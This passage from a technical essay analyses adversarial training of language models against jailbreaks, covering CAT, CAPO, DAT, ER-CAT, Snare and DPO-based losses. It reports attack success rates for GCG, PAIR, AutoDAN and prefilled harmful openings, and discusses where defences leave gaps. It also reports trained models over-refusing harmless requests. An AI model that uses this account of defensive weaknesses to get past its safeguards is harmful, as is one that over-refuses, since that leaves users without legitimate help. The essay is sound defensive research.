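There is some evidence that resistance to embedding attacks predicts resistance to text attacks. Across several versions of Gemma trained with CAPO, a preference-based relative of CAT, the loss reached by the continuous attack and the loss reached by GCG had a correlation of 0.99. However, the reported p-value fits a sample of only about four models. Both losses also measure the probability of a target response, so the correlation doesn't show much about harmful answers that begin differently. CAT makes a model resist small perturbations, but not unrestricted changes to the embeddings. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on the size of the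 added vectors, the continuous attack broke every model they tried it on.

### What the saving amounts to

The 299-fold saving in training cost mentioned earlier is relative to R2D2, and comes from counting passes through the model:

| Method | Passes in the whole run |
|---|---|
| R2D2 | 165,632,000 |
| CAPO | 552,960 |
| CAT | 234,000 |

The figure of 299 is the ratio of R2D2 to CAPO. The ratio of R2D2 to CAT is about 708. The count uses 2,000 training steps for R2D2, but the HarmBench paper reports 500. With 500 steps and everything else unchanged, CAT's advantage would fall to about 177-fold.

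The number of passes also doesn't translate directly into time, because a processor can handle many attack candidates at once. In Sheshadri and colleagues' own comparison on Llama 2 7B, their continuous method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer processor-hours. That is still a large saving in time and money, which is why most later work on these losses uses continuous attacks.

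### The chat template

R2D2's low score on harmless requests had gone unnoticed because common knowledge tests, unlike safety tests, normally leave out the chat template. The template is a set of special markers that show a chat model where the user's turn ends and its own begins, and a chatbot adds them to every message. A model that refuses too much in conversation can therefore still score well on a knowledge test such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions.

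The R2D2 model scored 61.7% on MMLU without the template, slightly higher than the ordinary Zephyr. With the template, it answered only 17 of the 40 harmless requests.

Those requests deliberately share HarmBench's grammar, so models should refuse everyday questions less often. When Xhonneux and colleagues put 5,700 MMLU questions to the models with the template on, R2D2 refused 308 of them, or about 5%. The Zephyr model trained with CAT refused 217, but no other CAT model refused more than 20.

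HarmBench mostly phrases harmful requests as commands. The R2D2 model refused commands, including a request for a story, but often answered the same request when it was phrased as a polite question. When the HarmBench requests were politely reworded, with no other attack, ASR was 12.5% for R2D2, 15% for Mistral with CAT and zero for Zephyr with CAT. These figures may be too low, since the judge missed some harmful answers.

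If all the harmful examples are commands and most of the harmless ones are not, a model can achieve a low loss on all three terms by refusing commands. Preventing this requires changing the data, for instance by adding harmless commands to the utility set, or using a different utility term.

### A penalty for changing the model

The utility term has another drawback. It trains the model to copy the answers in a dataset, and those may be worse than the answers the model would have given anyway. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore tried a replacement that compares the model with its former self:

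$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_{\theta_0} \,\|\, p_\theta\bigr) = \sum_y p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x_u)\, \log \frac{p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x_u)}{p_\theta(y \mid x_u)}$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before adversarial training. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise.

Suppose the original model answers a harmless question in one of two good ways, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the dataset contains only the second. The utility term is $-\ln 0.4 = 0.92$, so training shifts the model toward the second answer even though both are good. The KL penalty is at its minimum of zero, so it doesn't change the model. If the model starts refusing half the time, so that the answers' probabilities drop to 0.3 and 0.2, the penalty rises to $\ln 2 = 0.69$. If it refuses 99% of the time, the penalty is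 4.6.

Sheshadri and colleagues used the ordinary utility term for Llama 2 7B and the KL penalty for Llama 3 8B. With the penalty and their full method, which also perturbs the model's internal activations, Llama 3 8B kept nearly all its general ability. Its MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. Comparing two different models can't show that the penalty was responsible, but they report that the penalty generally worked better in their experiments. They suggest that it helps most when the model is more capable than the dataset.

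The KL penalty may also make cut-offs unnecessary. Hu and colleagues adopted it in their version of CAT, using Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, and removed the cut-offs because early tests showed that this improved robustness. They kept $\log p$ as the away term, so the loss again rewards ever smaller target probabilities. Presumably the KL penalty now restrains the model instead, since it too keeps growing as the model drifts toward refusing everything. It also acts on harmless prompts, where the damage would occur, whereas a cut-off only limits how far the target's probability can fall.

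Warden, proposed in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), keeps the three terms but changes how training averages them. CAT gives every harmful example the same weight, while Warden gives more weight to the examples with the highest adversarial loss, and a KL constraint limits how far the weights can move from equal. In the standard form of this technique, the weights are proportional to exp(loss/c), where c is a constant. If c is 1 and two examples have losses of 1 and 3, they get 12% and 88% of the weight. This concentrates training on the requests where the defence is weakest, though weakness is still measured by the likelihood of the target and the refusal.

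### A theory of why embedding attacks help

CAT trains on vectors that don't correspond to any text, so it isn't obvious why it should protect a model against text attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) proves a result about this for a much simpler model.

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to learn a rule from examples in its prompt. In the theory, a prompt is a list of $N$ solved examples $(x_i, y_i)$ followed by a new $x$, and the model has to predict the matching $y$. In each prompt, $y$ is a linear function of $x$, with coefficients drawn at random for that prompt. The model is a single linear attention layer, a simplified version of the layers in real language models, with a matrix $W$ that turns each input into an embedding. During training, an adversary can move the embedding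 of each example by up to $\epsilon$. At test time, the adversary instead moves the last $M$ inputs themselves, each by up to $\rho$. This models an attack that adds text to the end of a prompt.

Fu and Wang show that the trained model's error under the test attack is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + O(1).$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$ after training, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. They measure how much $W$ stretches inputs in different directions. Since $\epsilon$ is in the denominator, training against larger perturbations of the embeddings lowers the bound on the error from perturbed inputs.

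The proof assumes that the weights start from a particular symmetric arrangement and change in infinitely small steps, and that the embeddings have no more dimensions than the inputs. The result is for a model trained on an upper bound of the adversarial loss, because the adversarial loss itself was too hard to solve exactly.

Even within the theory, a smaller bound doesn't necessarily mean a better model. The singular values come from training and may change with $\epsilon$. If $W$ stays fixed while $\epsilon$ grows large, the formula for the trained model's prediction shrinks to zero whatever the prompt contains. Attacks can't change such a model's output, but it is useless, like a chatbot that refuses every request. Its error is constant, which the $O(1)$ term in the bound allows. The theorem therefore gives a reason why robustness can carry over from embeddings to inputs, but it doesn't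 show how much utility the model loses as a result.

It does suggest a change to the loss. The bound is smaller when the singular values are close together. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ and two singular values of 1, the fraction $\sum\sigma_i^4/(\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4)$ is about 1.9. With values of 1.5 and 0.5, it is 41. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty to CAT's loss, and call the result ER-CAT, for embedding-regularised CAT:

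$$\beta \sum_{i=1}^{d} \bigl(\sigma_i - \bar\sigma\bigr)^2,$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the mean singular value of the language model's embedding matrix.

They tested it on six open models with six attacks and 100 harmful requests, trying each jailbreak prompt five times. The ASR columns below are averages over the six attacks. Utility is the percentage of ordinary requests on which a judge preferred the model's answer to an older reference model's.

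| Model | ASR: original | ASR: CAT | ASR: ER-CAT | Utility: original | Utility: CAT | Utility: ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 60.1 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.2 | 12.4 | 5.7 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.8 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
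| Gemma 2B | 21.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT gives a better trade-off between utility and robustness. On Vicuna and Mistral, it recovered much of the lost utility with a small rise in ASR, and on Llama 2 and Qwen, it lowered ASR with little loss of utility. But on Llama 3.1 it lowered utility and raised ASR, and on Gemma it made almost no difference.

It is also hard to tell whether the penalty caused the gains. The CAT runs gave the toward and away terms a weight of 0.5, while the ER-CAT runs gave them 0.1. A weaker push toward refusal alone would be expected to preserve utility and raise ASR, which is what happened on Vicuna and Mistral. When Fu and Wang varied $\beta$ between 0.2 and 1.0 on Vicuna and Qwen, neither robustness nor utility followed a clear trend. They attribute this to the optimiser, which rescales gradients and may cancel out changes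 in the weighting. The penalty may instead have little effect. A run with the lower weight and no penalty would help separate the two explanations.

The more solid finding in the table is that CAT itself reduces the model's utility. Xhonneux and colleagues had measured a modest drop in Mistral 7B's conversational quality, from 6.7 to 5.8 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Fu and Wang used a later version of the same model, somewhat different training settings and a test that compares whole answers. They saw the model's win rate fall from 91% to 16%, even though they had chosen less strict cut-offs to protect utility.

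## Should the attacker and the defender optimise the same loss?

R2D2 and CAT use the same target response for attack and defence. The attack step raises the response's probability, and the away term lowers it. The min-max formula seems to require this, since it contains a single loss that one side maximises and the other minimises. Such a game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses.

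Robey and colleagues accept a zero-sum game over the classification error itself but object to replacing the error with a surrogate. Cross-entropy (with logarithms to base two) is an upper bound on the error, so a defender who makes it low also ensures that the error is low. But an attacker who raises an upper bound may leave the error unchanged. The attacker should instead maximise a lower bound, so that a high value guarantees a real mistake. The two losses therefore have to differ if each side needs a bound.

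### An example with ten classes

Suppose that a classifier chooses between ten classes and that an attacker can reach two altered versions of an image:

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Probability of a second class | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Probability of each of the other eight | 0.10 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy | 2.21 | 0.71 |
| Classifier's answer | Correct | Wrong |

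An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks image A and fails, although image B would have fooled the classifier.

With ten classes, a correct answer can have a cross-entropy loss as high as $\ln 10 = 2.30$, because the winning class needs a probability of at least one tenth. A wrong answer can have a loss as low as $\ln 2 = 0.69$. Between those two values, the loss doesn't determine whether the attack has worked. With 1,000 classes, this range extends to 6.91. Robey and colleagues write that the surrogate loss can be arbitrarily large without any error, but for cross-entropy that requires increasing the number of classes without limit.

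### The margin objective

For the attacker, Robey and colleagues propose the margin between a wrong class $j$ and the correct class $y$:

$$M_\theta(x, y)_j = f_\theta(x)_j - f_\theta(x)_y,$$

where $f_\theta(x)_j$ is the score that the classifier gives to class $j$. A positive margin means that a wrong class has beaten the correct one. If we use the probabilities in the table as scores, the largest margin is −0.01 for image A and 0.02 for image B, so this attacker picks B.

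They prove that if the largest margin over all wrong classes and all permitted changes to the image is positive, the change that achieves it fools the classifier. Otherwise, no permitted change does. The margin also varies smoothly with the image, so the attacker can follow its gradient and doesn't need a surrogate loss.

Even a perfect search for the highest cross-entropy can miss an input that a real classifier gets wrong. In an example from their appendix, the input is a point $(x_1, x_2)$ and the scores of the three classes are $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. At the starting point $(0, -1)$ the scores are 1, 0 and 0, and the first class is correct. The attacker may move the point by up to 0.8. Within that range, cross-entropy is highest at $(0, -0.2)$, where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the classifier is still right. The margin attack moves the point diagonally to about $(0.57, -0.43)$,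 where the scores are 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier wrongly picks the third class. The cross-entropy there is slightly lower, at 0.92 instead of 0.97.

The defender keeps cross-entropy, which gives a problem with two levels:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\bigl(f_\theta(x + \delta^*), y\bigr)\right] \quad \text{where} \quad \delta^* \in \arg\max_{\delta \in S}\, \max_{j \ne y} M_\theta(x + \delta, y)_j$$

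Here $\ell$ is cross-entropy and $S$ is the set of permitted changes. BETA (Best Targeted Attack) solves the attacker's part by searching separately for each wrong class and keeping the result with the largest margin. For ten classes, that takes nine searches per image.

### Results on photographs

Robey and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained the same kind of network with several methods and attacked two versions of each: the best one saved during training and the final one. PGD is the usual gradient search on cross-entropy, and APGD is a more automated form of it. TRADES and MART are established variants of adversarial training. The figures are accuracies in percent:

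| Training method | Unaltered images, final version | Under PGD: best → final | Under APGD: best → final |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.2 | 45.9 → 39.5 | 44.4 → 42.6 |
| TRADES | 81.4 | 47.8 → 42.9 | 43.3 → 41.3 |
| MART | 77.2 | 48.4 → 41.6 | 45.0 → 42.9 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.3 | 45.2 → 45.0 | 44.3 → 44.1 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 81.7 | 49.2 → 48.7 | 45.3 → 45.3 |

The drop from best to final is known as robust overfitting, in which the network gets worse late in training at resisting attacks on images it hasn't seen. It nearly disappears with BETA, and Robey and colleagues conclude that the wrong surrogate had caused it. The best versions differ much less than the final ones. Under APGD, ten-step BETA matches ordinary PGD training, so someone who stops training at the right moment gains little from BETA. BETA also runs nine searches for every one the other methods run, and the experiment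 doesn't separate the effect of the margin from that of the extra searching.

They also used BETA to measure the robustness of nine leading public models. Its estimates were within 0.2 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that took about five times as long. But an older attack that also aims at particular wrong classes matched or marginally outperformed BETA on all nine models.

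I think the claim that surrogates void all guarantees for adversarial training is too strong. With natural logarithms, as in the table, the error under any permitted change is at most the cross-entropy divided by $\ln 2$. If training gets the largest cross-entropy over all permitted changes below $\ln 2$ for some image, no change in $S$ can make the classifier misclassify it. So there is still a guarantee when the attacker and defender both use the upper bound, provided that training succeeds and the search finds the true maximum. The choice of attack matters when training can't get the loss that low, because the attack then determines which failures the defender works on. This is normal on CIFAR-10, where accuracies under attack are around 45%, and a cross-entropy attacker may keep giving the defender images like A.

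### Bounds on expected harm

Language models have an advantage over classifiers because their expected harm is already smooth. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) write the min-max problem so that the attacker maximises expected harm and the defender minimises it. In that form the game is zero-sum and needs no bound. Researchers use bounds because expected harm takes so much computation to estimate.

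The argument of Robey and colleagues can be extended to this case, though what follows is a derivation from the definitions and not a published result. Let $y^*$ be one complete harmful answer, including the token that ends it, and let $s$ be one complete refusal. Then for any prompt $x$,

$$p_\theta(y^* \mid x) \;\le\; H_\theta(x) \;\le\; 1 - p_\theta(s \mid x) \;\le\; -\log p_\theta(s \mid x).$$

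The first inequality holds because expected harm sums the probabilities of all harmful answers, and $y^*$ is only one of them. The other two inequalities are the bound on which the toward term is based.

If an attacker raises the probability of $y^*$ to 0.3, expected harm is therefore at least 0.3. Expected harm may not fall when a defender cuts that probability to zero, because the model may give the same advice in other words. The lower bound is valid for the attacker but rarely useful, because any particular long answer has a tiny probability even when harm is common.

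Attackers get round this by shortening the text to an opening, but the opening's probability is no longer a lower bound on expected harm. It can be higher or lower than expected harm, as it was for the two invented prompts compared earlier. Multiplying it by the share of the opening's continuations that are harmful would restore the lower bound, but measuring that share requires a judge.

The defender's guarantee comes from the toward term alone, since the target's probability doesn't appear in the upper bound. The away term may still help training, because under attack the refusal often loses probability to the target.

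The guarantee covers only the prompts on which someone has computed the refusal's probability. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with CAT, a gradient-guided text search succeeded on 4% of requests, but prompts generated by a different kind of language model succeeded on 88%.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove a related result token by token. Suppose a model is partway through a harmful answer, and the away term has cut the probability of the next word in one reference answer to zero. The loss is the same whether the model gives the freed probability to a word that starts a refusal or to a synonym that continues the harmful answer. Their proof lets the next-token probabilities at different points vary independently. A real network computes all of them from the same weights, so lowering one harmful continuation may well lower others. Training may therefore do better than the loss alone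 guarantees.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues looked for this gap in a Qwen2.5 14B model trained with Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), a method from Hu and colleagues that applies CAT's toward and away terms to many generated variants of each harmful request. The model almost always refused plain harmful requests. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the model stopped refusing directly. It mostly produced broken text, which the loss had also left open, and complied only in a minority of cases.

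### The price of a single refusal

The bound $1 - p_\theta(s \mid x)$ treats every response except one as a failure. If a model gives each of two equally good refusals half the time, its expected harm is zero, but the bound is 0.5 and the toward term is 0.69. Training will move probability from one refusal to the other, which makes the model no safer.

Something like this happened with DAT. Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 100,000 responses from Qwen2.5 14B to plain harmful requests before and after training. Before training, 99,699 were distinct. Afterwards, 268 were, and one of these made up 99.66% of the sample.

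They also measured how the training changed the probability of fixed texts. These are changes in the average log probability per token, over at most the first 16 tokens:

| Model | Its own usual refusal | Other models' refusals | Generic refusals | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B with DAT | +4.0 | −32.8 | −45.5 | −105.8 |
| Llama 3 8B with DAT | +2.8 | −6.2 | −9.6 | −23.3 |

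Harmful answers fell furthest, as intended, but nearly every refusal other than the stock one fell too. The toward term may not be the only cause, because DAT also contains an away term. However, a Llama model that had only one round of ordinary fine-tuning on refusals showed the same pattern on a much smaller scale. The stock refusal also spread to harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, the Qwen model gave the stock refusal 112 times.

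A different upper bound avoids this penalty on variety. Akhondzadeh and colleagues train the model under attack to match the probabilities that a frozen copy of it assigns when it sees only the plain request. They prove that if the two distributions are close, the two versions must refuse about equally often. The inequality behind the proof holds for any kind of response, so it also bounds harm:

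$$H_\theta(x') \;\le\; H_{\theta_0}(x) + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x') \,\|\, p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)}$$

Here $x'$ is the attacked prompt, $x$ is the plain request and $\theta_0$ is the frozen copy. If the copy's expected harm is 0.01 and the divergence is 0.02, expected harm under attack is at most 0.11. Any answer the copy would have given is now acceptable.

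This bound can easily become too loose to be useful, though. The divergence adds up over the tokens of a response, so an average of 0.01 per token over 200 tokens gives 2, at which point the bound exceeds 1 and rules out nothing. The loss used in training is also an approximation.

The method kept refusals varied on Qwen, with 99,981 distinct responses out of 100,000, and raised the probability of all three groups of refusals in the table. But the model answered only 31% of the XSTest questions, compared with 50% after DAT and 84% before this training, so training towards a single refusal can't be the whole explanation for over-refusal.

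### Which losses do current defences pair?

In R2D2 and CAT, the attacker's loss includes only the target response, while the defender's also includes the refusal. The games are therefore already non-zero-sum, although nobody chose the two losses to serve as bounds from opposite sides.

For DAT, the formula that Hu and colleagues give has the attack maximise the toward and away terms together:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \bigl[\log p_\theta(t \mid x + \delta) - \log p_\theta(s \mid x + \delta)\bigr]$$

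(They also describe this step as CAT, whose attack leaves out the refusal, so their code may not follow the formula.) The difference has the same form as BETA's margin, with the refusal as the correct class and the target as the only wrong one. It is positive when the target is more likely than the refusal. For a classifier, a positive margin would mean that the attack has succeeded, but a language model may be unlikely to give either response, and there are far too many harmful answers to try one at a time, as BETA does with wrong classes.

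Xhonneux and colleagues leave two other options for future work. One is to compute the attack for the toward term by making the refusal less likely, without aiming at a particular harmful text. The other is to compute a separate attack for each term, which would need more computation.

The objectives can disagree completely. Suppose that the attack step can reach three changes to a prompt's embeddings, with these invented probabilities:

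| | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target response | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Fixed refusal | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Any other response | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.969 |
| Log probability of the target (R2D2, CAT) | **−1.20** | −2.30 | −6.91 |
| Target minus refusal (DAT's formula) | −0.69 | **0.69** | −3.40 |
| Negative log probability of the refusal (untested) | 0.51 | 3.00 | **3.51** |

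Each attack picks the change with the highest value in its row. CAT's attack picks a change under which the model still refuses 60% of the time, so expected harm can't exceed 0.40. Expected harm could be far higher under changes 2 and 3. If most of the other responses are harmful answers with unusual openings, CAT has trained on the least serious of the three changes. If they are politely worded refusals or gibberish, CAT has trained on the right change, and training against the other two attacks is wasted effort.

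One theoretical advantage of attacking the refusal is that, if the worst permitted change still leaves the refusal likely, the upper bound on harm holds for all permitted changes. CAT's attack can't establish that, because the change that most favours the target need not be the one that most suppresses the refusal. The drawback, which Robey and colleagues found with cross-entropy, is that the attack may settle on changes that merely confuse the model.

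*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) mismatches the two losses more deliberately. It defends against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent reads. For each training example, it generates up to 240 candidate injections, guided by a judge's scores. It then trains the model with a different kind of loss, which compares the likelihood of an answer to the user's request with that of an answer to the injected instruction. Across three strong attacks, training on these injections cut attack success rates by factors of 1.5 to 14.5 compared with the previous best defence. Improving the defender's loss cut them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

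So a judge-guided attack and a likelihood-based defence can work well together, though Chen and colleagues didn't compare this with a matched pair. Prompt injection is also closer to classification than jailbreaking is, since the model has a definite right thing to do, namely answer the user as if the injection weren't there. (The game in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) is non-zero-sum for another reason: its attacker and defender have rewards that aren't exact opposites.)

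### Does the target-likelihood loss cover every attack?

A defender could reasonably ignore most of this if the target-likelihood loss captured what all attacks have in common. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) claim in *Snare* that the loss captures the weakness in the model that an attack exploits, whether a gradient search, a language model or a person produced the prompt.

Their defence depends heavily on this loss. It uses 100 rare tokens as traps and trains the model so that prompts containing them look promising to a search, while keeping the target response unlikely. The search should then either get stuck or end with a prompt that can be detected by its trap tokens. However, Du and colleagues define the attacker's goal as maximising expected harm, meaning the probability of a response that counts as a jailbreak. Their claim therefore depends on the loss tracking expected harm.

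Some of their results support it. On average over three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, Snare reduced ASR from 38% to 4% for prompts written by people, from 41% to 8% for an attack that breaks requests into parts, and from 17% to 6% for PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request. Du and colleagues designed Snare against attacks that search for a string of tokens to append to the request, so its protection carried over to these three attacks, which work differently. It carried over less well on Qwen2.5 7B, where the attack that breaks requests into parts still succeeded 21% of the time and PAIR fell only from 14% to 10%.

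Other results count against the claim. Du and colleagues ran a longer gradient-guided search on the defended Qwen model, using full knowledge of the traps. Between 1,000 and 4,000 steps, the average loss fell from 1.19 to 0.95, but the success rate stayed at zero. They reasonably present this as evidence that the defence holds, though it is equally evidence that a lower loss doesn't bring more harm on this model. Snare works partly by breaking the connection between loss and harm, after which the loss is a poor guide to what a different attack might achieve.

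The results for AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts, illustrate the weak attacker that Robey and colleagues describe. AutoDAN counts any reply that isn't a refusal as a success. The probability of not refusing is only an upper bound on the probability of harm, and Snare exploits the gap between the two by training the model to give a harmless reply that contains no refusal. On two of the three models, every success that AutoDAN counted was false, and on the third, 96% were false.

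Du and colleagues' main result is a fall in average attack success rate from 53% to 1%, but this counts only the successes they couldn't trace. In total, 124 of 1,500 attempts (8.3%) succeeded, and the rate was 30% for an attack designed to transfer between models. They traced all of that attack's successes, but only after the model had given the harmful answer.

Du and colleagues' adaptive attacks avoided the traps, were penalised for using them or searched for longer, but all of them still minimised the target-likelihood loss. An attack that maximised expected harm, which Du and colleagues describe as the attacker's goal, would be a much harder test, as it was for the model with circuit breakers.

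## Do preference losses train refusal better than plain likelihood?

R2D2 and CAT use separate loss terms for the refusal and the target response. A preference loss combines the two into one term, which depends only on how much more the model favours one answer over the other. Developers already use such losses to train chat models on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. The most common is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Meta used for Llama 3.

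In safety training, the preferred answer is a refusal $s$ and the rejected one is a harmful answer $t$. DPO compares the model with a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this training, whose weights are $\theta_0$:

$$g_\theta(x) = \log \frac{p_\theta(s \mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(s \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(t \mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(t \mid x)}, \qquad L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta g_\theta(x)}}$$

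The gap $g$ starts at zero, where the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. As the gap widens, the loss falls toward zero at a rate set by the constant $\beta$.

### A wider gap with fewer refusals

Suppose that two training runs start from the same model and end in different places. The probabilities are invented, and $\beta$ is 0.5:

| | Before training | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
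| Harmful answer in the pair | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All other responses | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Negative log likelihood of the refusal | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.20 |

Run B has the lower DPO loss, even though its model gives the refusal half as often as before. Run A does better on plain likelihood. Expected harm can't exceed 0.10 under run A, but it could be as high as 0.70 under run B, depending on what the other responses contain.

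Run B has the advantage because the gap is measured in logarithms. Raising the refusal's probability from 0.60 to 1 would widen the gap by only 0.51, while cutting the harmful answer's from 0.20 to 0.01 widens it by 3.00. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can minimise the loss just by lowering the probability of the rejected answer, whatever the probability of the preferred one.

The refusal is most likely to lose probability when it resembles the rejected answer. The model computes both probabilities from the same weights, so an update that makes one answer less likely tends to make the other less likely too. According to *DPO-Shift* (2025), the model then becomes more likely to give responses that are neither preferred nor rejected. To counter this, *DPO-Shift* multiplies the rejected answer's part of the gap by a factor below one.

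*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports that DPO training meant solely to make two chat models refuse unsafe prompts made them refuse less often. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B. Results on new prompts were similar. The models had written both answers in each preference pair, and for more than 70% of the prompts both were refusals.

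Those are unusually bad pairs for a defence. The two texts in an R2D2 or CAT pair have much less in common.

### CAPO

CAPO uses the same kind of pair and the same continuous attack as CAT. Its outer step then minimises a squared loss called IPO (identity preference optimisation):

$$\left( \log \frac{p_\theta(s \mid x + \delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(s \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(t \mid x + \delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(t \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta} \right)^2$$

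(The paper prints a minus sign in front, which suits DPO's logarithm but would make training increase the square.)

The loss is lowest when the gap is exactly $1/(2\beta)$. For Gemma, $\beta$ was 0.25, so the desired gap was 2. At that gap, the refusal's odds against the target are $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times those in the reference model. A larger gap raises the loss, so CAPO doesn't need CAT's cut-offs.

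The attack $\delta$ affects only the trained model's probabilities, because the reference model receives the plain request. Suppose the original model gives the refusal a probability of 0.60 and the target 0.01, and the attack changes these to 0.20 and 0.30. The gap is then −4.5 and the loss is 42. The loss reaches zero only if the model under attack favours the refusal over the target more strongly than the original did without an attack.

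If the reference model were also given the attack, the gap would start at zero. The trained model could then reach a gap of 2 with a refusal probability of 0.59 and a target probability of 0.12, which is still a weak defence. Xhonneux and colleagues had a more practical reason to give the reference model the plain request. Attacking its input made training unstable in their DPO experiments. They suspect the plain request works because the reference model already gives the refusal roughly the right probability without the attack.

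CAPO also trains without any harmless conversations. Xhonneux and colleagues explain that the loss implicitly penalises divergence from the original model, which keeps it from refusing everything. This protection is indirect, since the loss uses only two texts per harmful request and doesn't measure how the model answers harmless ones. Much of the protection probably comes from the limited gap. In tests on Gemma with $\beta$ between 0 and 0.5, the smallest values, which call for the widest gaps, lowered the MMLU score to about 25%, no better than guessing on four-option questions. The largest values gave 38%.

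The table compares CAPO with CAT on the two models that had both. The in-context attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance. The first four columns give ASR in percent on 40 requests:

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | In-context | Harmless requests answered (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 42 | 100 | 5.8 |
| Gemma with CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 100 | 4.6 |
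| Gemma with CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | 100 | 4.6 |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 85 | 97.5 | 8.1 |
| Phi-3-mini with CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 0 | 65 | 7.4 |
| Phi-3-mini with CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17.5 | 90 | 7.5 |

On Phi-3-mini, CAPO stopped the PAIR attack, which CAT had not affected, and the model refused far fewer harmless requests than with CAT. The paper reports complete robustness for this model, but that claim leaves out the in-context attack. On Gemma, CAPO did no better than CAT overall. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the CAPO runs lasted 20 epochs instead of five and used smaller perturbations.

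A more direct test kept the preference loss and removed the attack step. GCG's success rate then changed by at most 2.5 percentage points, or one request, on either model, so the preference loss alone gave no protection against GCG. Training with an attack of just one gradient step, instead of ten, cut GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 points. Some later work has accordingly changed the attack. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, MixAT adds some text attacks to the continuous ones at a similar running time.

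### What DPO's gradient does

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, trace DPO's weakness at refusal to its gradient. Each update makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely, and multiplies both changes by

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta g}}.$$

The factor $w$ is 0.5 at the start and 0.24 at the end of run B. If the harmful answer's probability then falls to 0.0001 while the refusal's stays at 0.30, $w$ drops to 0.03 and training nearly stops, even though the model gives the refusal only 30% of the time.

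The gradient also neglects all other responses. Following Zhao and colleagues, treat each response as a single token with a score that the model converts into a probability. For the model in run B, one step on each loss would push the scores in these directions:

| | Refusal | Harmful answer in the pair | All other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Push from DPO | +0.12 | −0.12 | 0 |
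| Push from plain likelihood | +0.70 | −0.01 | −0.69 |

DPO and plain likelihood would both make the refusal more likely if each response's score could change independently. But the scores depend on shared weights, so a DPO update can also raise the scores of other responses, and nothing in its gradient counteracts this. Plain likelihood lowers those scores directly. Like DPO's, its gradient on the refusal shrinks during training, but only as the refusal's probability approaches 1.

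Trained models provide some evidence of this. After a harmful opening, the DPO models gave refusals a lower average probability than the original models did.

### DOOR and W-DOOR

Zhao and colleagues propose to split the two jobs again. Their loss, DOOR (dual-objective optimisation for refusal), is

$$-\log p_\theta(s \mid x, t_{<k}) \;+\; \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(t \mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(t \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

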